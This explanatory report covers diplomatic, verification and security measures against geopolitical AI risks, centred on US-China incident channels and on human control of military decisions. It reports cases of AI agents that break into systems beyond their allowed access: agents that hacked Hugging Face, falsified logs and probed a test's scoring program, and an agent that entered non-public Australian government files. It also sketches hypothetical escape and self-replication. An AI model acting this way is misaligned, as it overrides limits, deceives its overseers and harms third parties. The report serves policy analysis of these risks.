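# Diplomatic, verification and security measures against geopolitical risks from advanced AI

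## The risks between states and the claim to be tested

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can cause crises between countries as well as harm inside them. A government may mistake a runaway program for a foreign attack, or come to believe that a rival's laboratory will soon make its own army useless. The geopolitical risks of AI are dangers like these, which arise between states or which one state's AI creates for others. Officials and researchers have proposed many measures against them, including telephone lines between capitals, inspections of data centres and threats of sabotage. Most of the discussion concerns the United States and China, which are far ahead of other countries in AI. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November Presidents Trump and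 Xi agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI.

### Compute, weights and verification

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, includes in it a laboratory's chips, data centres and electricity. A laboratory divides its compute among serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research, all of which use the same chips. An inspector who has counted the chips in a building therefore knows roughly how much work they can do, but not what they are being used for.

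Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Regulators have begun to use this measure to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), reports that South Korean rules use about 10²⁶ FLOP (a hundred million billion billion operations) as one reference point, and that a Chinese framework has a tier for advanced systems near the same level. Any such number becomes outdated because better algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute.

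Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can recall these open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which the states involved can determine whether the others are complying. Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, and the practical question is usually how large a violation could stay hidden and for how long.

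Much of the literature also focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and on superintelligence, which would be far more capable still. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. Several of the dangers do not require either AGI or superintelligence.

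### Seven dangers

The examples in this list are hypothetical.

1. Misread incidents: an AI agent escapes from a company's test and disables a port abroad, and the government there takes the failure for an act of war.
2. Military decisions made by machines: a warning system mistakes a satellite launch for a missile, and a commander with four minutes to decide follows its advice.
3. A race that cuts safety: a company drops its last month of testing because a foreign competitor is about to release a stronger model.
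4. Preventive attack: a state that expects to fall behind for good destroys its rival's largest data centre while it still can.
5. Theft and spread: spies copy the weights of a frontier model, and a terrorist group that obtains the copy uses it to design a pathogen.
6. Loss of control across borders: an AI system copies itself onto rented servers in several countries, and no single government can switch it off.
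7. Lasting dependence: a small country runs its hospitals, tax office and army on a foreign model, and the supplier's government threatens to cut off access during a trade dispute.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Accidents are the best documented, at least on a small scale. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, lists agents that wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information and disrupted online services. He applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that failures in complex, tightly coupled systems interact faster than operators can understand them, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. If Jackson is right, strange events that governments could misread will happen regularly. However, his examples involve harm to firms and individuals, so they provide little evidence of how a defence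 ministry would react to such an accident.

The Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching nuclear weapons, is a precedent for automated military decisions. Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and that AI will in any case leave leaders less time in a crisis. They grant that a machine might sometimes decide more rationally than a frightened human.

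Preventive attack is the most disputed item. A state might consider it for fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on the others. To show the US Senate how suddenly a lead might appear, Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND asked in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) what Washington would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as able as the top 1% of humans. But programming ability would not by itself disarm a rival's submarines. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a state with a decisive advantage would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which demands much of the technology. The political scientist James Fearon, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and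 International Security* (2025), doubts that even AGI could do this against a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody can rehearse a disarming strike and the defender can respond with decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery.

Fearon's argument would settle the matter if states acted on the true balance of power. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, replies in effect that they act on what their leaders believe. A government could strike to prevent an advantage that was never technically possible. Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for restraint, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Yet they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger seems to depend heavily on what each side can learn about the other.

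Theft seems more ordinary and more likely. An article in War on the Rocks, a journal on defence policy, argues that American laboratories remain open to espionage and sabotage, and that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months. Dependence can also lead to war. Todd's *What would actually reduce AI risk* warns that countries expecting to fall permanently behind might attack first, and proposes a treaty that would share the benefits of AI in exchange for restraint.

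### A few causes, a few measures

An optimist could build the following argument on this list:

The first premise is that the seven risks have only a few causes: governments communicate poorly when something goes wrong, they cannot observe what a rival's computers are doing, and AI models are insecure.

Premise 2: Since each cause feeds several risks, a measure that removes one cause reduces several risks at once.

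Premise 3: Rivals can adopt such measures out of self-interest, without trusting each other and without ending their competition.

Premise 4: The problems that remain, such as job losses, arise mainly within countries, and each government can deal with its own.

A small set of diplomatic, verification and security measures can manage most of the international danger from AI, and national policy can handle the rest.

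The claim depends mostly on the second premise, which has some support. If two governments could each confirm that the other had no secret training run under way, each would have less reason to hurry its own companies past their safety tests or to bomb a data centre on a rumour. Similarly, the security controls that stop a spy from taking a model's weights out of a laboratory also make it harder for a misbehaving model to get out by itself.

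The third premise has some historical support. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, recall that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. It is much less certain that a comparable AI safeguard would be as easy to separate from the secrets around it. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that safety work can improve a rival's capabilities as a side effect.

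The argument is a composite. Several writers come near parts of it, and the GCSP article comes closest. It lists four shared fears: cyberattacks that escalate, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. To address these, it recommends a common compute threshold, tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and reports of serious incidents within about 72 hours. It says that aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow, practical steps. But the article does not treat everything else as domestic, since it expects the powers to keep competing for chips, capital and capability. Its four fears also leave out preventive attack and lasting dependence. Much of its evidence for agreement consists of national laws and voluntary frameworks, which show that governments share concerns but not that they would accept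 checks by one another.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes only four institutions: domestic regulation, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an agreement on advanced chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies. The last of these belongs to one side of the rivalry. Todd lists eleven priorities, including secure laboratories and the tracking of compute, but also research on making AI systems do what their makers intend, and defences against pandemics. Better communication or inspection could not replace either of the last two. He thinks the eleven together could greatly improve humanity's chances, but that no single one guarantees anything.

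*What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* partly supports Premise 4. It argues that international cooperation takes considerable resources and that not every AI issue needs it. The paper sorts nine policy areas by four considerations: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can move to jurisdictions with looser rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and whether national rules must be compatible. It finds that oversight of compute providers, tests of models and incident monitoring are strong candidates for international treatment, and that data privacy is a weaker one. This supports dividing the work between international and national policy, but an issue left to national policy may not stay national, because harm that begins in one country can later cross a border.

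### Three rival views

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, wants sustained talks with Beijing about AI risk, but in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) he explains why nuclear treaties are a poor template. Arms control needs something to count, and inspectors can count missiles but not algorithms. The same model may help a chemist and a weapons maker. The risks come from terrorists and misaligned systems as well as states, private companies do most of the American work, and experts disagree about how capable the technology will become. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors could tell them apart only by looking into a country's military and economic secrets. Politics is also an obstacle. Chatham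 House, the London institute, reports that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, while Washington prefers to shield its industry from regulation.

These objections are strong against a treaty on what AI may do, but weaker against one on large concentrations of chips, which are physical objects in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Vaynman and Volpe themselves propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would enforce visible differences between military and civilian systems. The disagreement is therefore about whether compute is a good enough stand-in for the activities that governments fear.

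Other writers locate the trouble in rivalry itself, so that hotlines and inspections would treat symptoms. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the point as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. Country i values its own capability m_i and dislikes its rival's capability m_j:

U_i = m_i − ψ·m_j, with ψ > 0

Here ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. Suppose ψ = 1 and each country can raise its capability by 5 units with careful safety work or by 10 units without it. Cutting safety improves a country's position relative to its rival by 5 units whatever the rival does, so each is tempted to cut it. If both do, they end up level, as they would if both were careful, but with less safety.

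The formula, though, has no term for a catastrophe that harms both countries. Gan's model includes one, and mutual restraint then becomes possible if each country gains at least as much from restraint as it spends on monitoring the other closely enough to make cheating unattractive. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium too. Rivalry and secrecy thus look more like two parts of one problem than competing explanations, since a country that would accept mutual restraint will still race if it cannot check the other. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says that competition pushes laboratories to cut corners and that no credible mechanism exists to verify what they claim about their models, training runs or safety measures.

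Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that keeping American laboratories in the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberspace, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Sarah Kreps also argues for speed, but her case does not require an American victory. She thinks the most dangerous period is the ambiguous one before AGI, when states can only guess at one another's abilities, and that a faster and more transparent race would shorten it. Miles Brundage objects that speed makes companies and countries careless. Kreps's argument also needs transparency as much as speed, and a close race gives both sides a motive to hide their work.

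A lead can give a country time to manage the risks, and IFP, an American policy institute, argues that it would also give Washington leverage. IFP recommends both a longer US lead and public research on verification. The case for relying on a lead instead of agreements is weaker, because a lead protects only the country that has it, may not last, and could itself tempt a frightened rival to strike.

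### Three questions for any measure

Measures differ in which risks they reduce. A hotline may clear up a misread incident but do nothing for a country that depends on foreign models. Some measures also work against each other. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, reports his warning that progress on one risk could unintentionally worsen another. For example, the secrecy that protects a laboratory from theft could plausibly also keep a nervous rival from learning that it has nothing to fear. Wherever this happens, the premise that the risks have common causes fails.

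After the Shenzhen meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work in practice. A promise that others cannot check may still have value as a signal or as a standard for a country's own officers, but it cannot reassure a rival that expects to be cheated. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets a higher standard for any regime that restrains AI development: states must believe that others will detect violations and respond to them.

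States may stop keeping an agreement when their interests change, and technology can shift those interests without anyone breaking a rule. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the weaker power initially needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused. Chips keep accumulating during the pause, so after two years the weaker power could secretly catch up in under six months, leaving the leader that much less time to respond. Politics can shift interests faster. *The Closing Window* considers what would happen if more countries developed advanced AI, each with its own conditions for joining an agreement, or if the United States and China went to war. In a war, even basic diplomacy would break down just when both governments felt the most pressure to build stronger systems.

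## Government channels for warning of AI incidents

An incident channel is an agreed line for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents. It is one of the least demanding measures available, since it needs no inspectors and doesn't restrict research. Its main purpose is to keep a government from mistaking another country's accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

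### From detection to containment

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, and the agent breaks into a Chinese port's computers. The company has to notice the intrusion and tell the US government. US officials have to judge the intrusion serious enough to pass on, and then inform Beijing. Finally, technicians in both countries have to stop the agent and repair the damage.

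To notice the intrusion, the company must record what its agents do, review the records quickly and be able to match them to an outside complaint. AI developers already do some of this, each in its own way. But the records can be inaccurate. The American broadcaster VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

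Reporting to the government requires a legal duty, a deadline and an office that can handle technical reports at any hour. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic systems that oblige major AI companies to report serious incidents. Some such laws exist, but California's sends reports to a state office, not to the federal officials who would use the channel. In July 2026 the White House announced a related institution, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities called Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, in which engineers from industry and government rank and fix flaws together. Gold Eagle does not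 handle misbehaving agents, but it gives companies and officials some practice in running a technical desk together. The Treasury, which helps run it, also leads the AI talks with China.

Officials must then decide whether the event is one they have promised to report. Proposed definitions of a reportable incident differ a good deal. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke in September of incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's Ukrainian report *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026).

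The port intrusion would meet Triolo's test immediately, but it would meet Chan's only if cranes stopped or cargo went missing, which officials in Washington might not learn for days. A threshold based on what the agent did is therefore better suited to early warning than one based on the harm that followed. However, if agents often stray onto foreign websites, duty officers may receive so many notices that they stop reading them carefully. A graded scale could help. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both countries' leaders. Minor intrusions could presumably stay with technicians. Sisson also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better, because a government has a reason to disclose a mistake by one of its companies but not an attack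 of its own.

To pass the warning on, each side needs a contact point staffed day and night, a way to authenticate messages and a standard form that translators can handle quickly. Triolo thinks notification would probably need some dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Beijing would also have to believe the message. A state that had ordered the intrusion could also call it an accident, so a warning would be more convincing with evidence, such as the network addresses the agent used and proof that the company had shut the agent down.

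Containment requires work in both countries, because the American company can switch off the agent's servers but only the port's own technicians can restore its systems. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article on the Beijing summit of May 2026, reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. As of mid-November 2026, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. In practice, only company monitoring and some domestic reporting exist.

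### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

An incident in Australia shows how much time can pass before a government has anything to report. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with data on the country's public health insurance.

- 18 June 2026: the agent opened the non-public files.
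- August: OpenAI learned of the event.
- 10 September: OpenAI told the Australian government, 84 days after the event.

Depending on the day in August, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover what its agent had done, and a further 10 to 40 days to tell the government. The total delay before a foreign government hears of an incident is a sum of four parts:

T = d + r + j + m

Here d is the time to detect the event, r the time to report it at home, j the time officials need to judge it against the threshold, and m the time to send the message. A hotline shortens only m, which would have been minutes. If a law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovery, as the GCSP article recommends for serious incidents, the government would have heard between 47 and 77 days after the event. That would have been an improvement, but most of the delay would have remained because OpenAI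 had to detect the event before it could report it.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached records tied to individual patients, so the case would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Australia is also an American ally, so OpenAI could tell its authorities directly. An American company would probably want the US government to explain a similar intrusion to a Chinese ministry on its behalf.

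The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 came to light much faster and in a different order, with the victim learning of it first. The agents attacked from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible four days later, on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, those four days could have been dangerous. Chinese officials would have been looking for a culprit. If they had asked over the hotline, American officials could truthfully have said only that they knew of no American operation, and Beijing might have come to see that answer as a lie once it learned where the agents came from. The attack would also have looked deliberate. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents'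 behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked. METR published that explanation on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

A useful channel should therefore let governments ask questions as well as send warnings. The victim's government would describe the intrusion, and the other government would ask its companies to search their records for a match. This would help most when the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did. It would have helped in the Australian case only if the website's operators had noticed something wrong before OpenAI did.

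### Talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

The two governments have discussed AI risks intermittently. At Woodside, California, in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for another. The Geneva talks did not lead to a regular dialogue, and people often describe them as a failure, but *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits them with an agreement later that year on human control over nuclear weapons. After that agreement, the two sides held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

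The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue. Bessent said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. They began after eighteen weeks, on 20 September, when American negotiators met a team under Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. According to LB.ua, Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents.

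Trump and Xi approved the idea at their Washington summit later that week. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), agree in substance but differ in some wording.

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
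| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred word for AI in general, although specialists use it for systems far more capable than people. In that sense, it would exclude every incident so far. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but it did not adopt the term. The difference probably matters little as long as the two sides define a reportable incident by what happened rather than by the kind of system involved. Neither text contains a definition,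 a deadline or the name of an office. A note after the Chinese list added that the two militaries would conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

Chinese negotiators seem to have known how much was missing. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, one person involved in the talks said that time had been very short in September and that the specifics would wait until November. The commentary lists what the two sides would have to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if a country fails to report. It also argues that a channel would be useful in the longer term, because without notifications governments would have no record of cases from which to learn how these risks develop.

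In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary had not listed this work.

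Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new chip restrictions. In its account of the meeting, China called for more coordination on AI safety, and Bessent reported an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. The incident channel made no visible progress. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism whose scope and operation "remain unclear". That is weaker than the September texts, in which the two countries agreed to establish a channel, though the newspaper may have been paraphrasing loosely.

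The dialogue has already held a formal session if one counts the AI talks in New York, which were part of a trade round that took place before the leaders announced the dialogue. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the round had included the countries' first dialogue on AI, under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House text also refers to the "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date of the next session as 27 November. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due in November. It is unconfirmed whether the delegations met on the 27th, and there is no sign that the channel has begun to operate.

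The trade mechanism puts the dialogue under He and Bessent, senior officials who can easily reach their presidents. But the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if the trade talks collapsed, the people responsible for AI incidents might stop speaking to each other too. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that summits become valuable when they build enough institutional capacity that presidents don't have to step into every dispute. A staffed incident desk outside the trade talks would be a modest example of such capacity.

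### Cold War precedents

In 1963 the American and Soviet governments installed a direct teletype link, known as the hotline, so that they could exchange messages faster. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Washington had needed about half a day to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The hotline proved valuable during the Middle East war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were only going to the ship's aid.

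Johnson could send that message because he knew where his own aircraft were going. No American official could have given a similar assurance in the first days after the Hugging Face attack, when even OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. In 1962 the governments had the facts and needed a faster way to share them. A fast line is easy to build for AI incidents, but governments learn late what there is to report.

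The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 covered conduct as well as communication. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other, and some had collided. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other's formations, to refrain from simulated attacks on each other's ships, to use common signals and to announce dangerous exercises in advance. Their officers met every year to review what had gone wrong, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations. This kind of professional contact seems a better model for AI than a hotline between presidents, because most AI incidents will be too technical and too minor for presidents to handle.

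Rules of conduct could also prevent some incidents. Both OpenAI cases occurred during the company's own training or testing. The two countries might agree, for example, that developers must keep agents off the open internet while the agents practise hacking. METR described the Hugging Face agents as only supposedly isolated, so such a rule would probably have to include regular checks that the isolation works.

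The closest legal model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation two days after the accident, before the Soviet government had said anything publicly. The convention requires a state to notify others at once if an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that crosses a border and could matter for another state's safety. It also specifies what the notice should contain, including the time, place and nature of the accident, its probable cause and the weather conditions that will carry the material.

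An AI convention could copy this structure, with a trigger based on likely effects across borders and a short list of facts to send. The incentive to report would be hard to reproduce. Radiation spreads and any country with instruments can measure it, so a government gains little by hiding a large release. An AI intrusion may leave few traces, and those who find them may not know whose agent it was, so a government may have more reason to keep quiet.

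All three precedents also depend on the other side answering. On 4 February 2023, shortly after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon requested a secure call between US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. The two defence ministries had the means to talk, but China objected to the shoot-down and did not want a conversation on American terms. Some Chinese strategists also suspect that crisis lines mainly make risky American behaviour safer for Americans.

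The balloon was a political dispute from the start, whereas a warning about an escaped AI agent would give Beijing information it could use. A notification channel can also be designed to require little of the recipient, since a duty officer can acknowledge a message without political permission to hold a conversation. Even so, the episode is a reason to doubt that a channel would work during a confrontation, when misreading an incident would be most dangerous.

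### Small results and leaked secrets

One criticism of the talks is that they achieve almost nothing. The Geneva meeting led to no second round, and after three summits in 2026 the incident channel still has no public definition or staff. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

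The other complaint is that talks give too much away. Trump, who says the United States leads China by at least a year, told reporters after the Washington summit, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). If an agent broke into a network through a previously unknown flaw, for example, a full incident report would reveal both the flaw and something of what the model can do. China has reservations too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports reciprocal incident reporting, but the newsletter article on the Beijing summit quotes her warning that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

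In partial reply to the first complaint, McGuire himself thinks dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the chance of misreading another state. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would be content at first with an exchange of views on the risks and on what each country can do about them at home. These goals are modest, and a conversation about risk would not have shortened the delay in the Australian case. But talks have little downside, and they are the only way to agree on a threshold. The Shenzhen meeting also went ahead three days after new chip restrictions, which suggests that AI diplomacy can survive some friction.

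States can reduce the danger of leaks by sending less. The nuclear convention requires facts that help neighbours protect themselves, and a state can comply without revealing its reactor's design. In the port example, the first notice would need only the time of the intrusion, the systems affected, the addresses the agent used, whether it was still running and whom to call. The port's own investigators could probably find some of this without help. Chan likewise suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, and Triolo expects that how long a channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information. A duty to report failures that stayed inside a laboratory would be harder to defend, because the rival would learn about the laboratory's models even though there had been no intrusion for it to misread.

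## Keeping humans in charge of military and nuclear decisions

The understanding on military AI that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 promises human control, which should keep software from starting or widening a war. The incident channel would instead help governments explain an accident after it happened. Hardly any government rejects human control in general terms, but governments disagree about how much a person must do before the control counts as real, because AI can shape a military decision long before anyone gives an order.

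### Where AI enters a decision

Suppose a navy is looking for a mobile missile launcher hidden among trucks on an enemy coast. AI could take part at five stages.

| Stage | What AI might do | What human control would require |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out possible launchers in drone and satellite images | People who know how often the software errs and can look at the raw images |
| Analysis | Combine images with radio signals and conclude that one truck is the launcher | An analyst who can see the evidence and has time to question it |
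| Recommendation | Rank targets, propose a weapon and estimate civilian deaths | An officer who sees alternatives, including no strike, and can reject the advice |
| Authorisation | Approve the strike when preset conditions are met | An accountable person who approves this particular attack |
| Execution | Guide the missile, and pick another truck if the first has moved | Limits on area, time and type of target, and a way to call off the attack |

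An officer can authorise a strike without controlling much of it. If the screen shows only a red box labelled "launcher, 94%", the officer is approving the software's judgement with no other information to check it against. Much of the military interest in AI concerns the stages between collecting information and acting on it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe the Pentagon's plan to link the command systems of its forces, whose three parts are "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is most important in the second, where it sorts incoming information to speed up commanders' decisions.

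On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A state that gave Petrov's job to software could lose this human check on warning data, even if its leader still made every launch decision.

In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members, even though soldiers had approved the launch. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers had very little time and few means to check. People tend to accept a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, and time pressure probably makes this worse.

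### Nuclear and conventional weapons

Nuclear command gives militaries less reason to use AI than conventional war does. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) explains that nuclear plans mostly concern large targets that officers chose in advance, while conventional forces have to find small targets that move. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, or about one every four minutes. At that rate, a single team reviewing every strike would have had about four minutes for each, while twenty teams sharing the work would have had about 80 minutes per strike. Human control of conventional strikes therefore depends partly on how many trained people a military is willing to pay for.

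The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is decent evidence about ordinary procurement, though an army is unlikely to advertise its most secret nuclear projects.

Conventional and nuclear command are less clearly separated before authorisation. The American plan that Fujimoto and Benz describe includes an effort to integrate nuclear command, control and communications with the rest of the system. Sharing sensors and networks has military advantages, but an AI error about a conventional battle could then reach the people who advise the president on nuclear weapons.

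### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not address the stages leading up to it. On other military uses of AI, the two presidents only stressed prudence and responsibility.

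France and the United Kingdom have promised more broadly to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which would plausibly include Petrov's job as well as the president's or prime minister's. In the United States, Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section focuses more on execution than the Lima sentence does, but it is a statement of policy that Congress could change.

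In December 2025 the UN General Assembly went further than Lima. In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear states to publish doctrines explaining how they would ensure it. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, according to United Nations records, with Russia and France among the opponents. The United States also opposed it, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* indicates. Every nuclear-weapon state either abstained or voted against (RSIS, *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, 2026), so neither of the countries that made the Lima promise supported a resolution that quoted it. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons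 also called for human control, but the nuclear powers did not attend their conference (Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

The Shenzhen understanding extends to conventional war, but the public knows it mainly through Bessent's account. He told CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report on the news site AsiaOne. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

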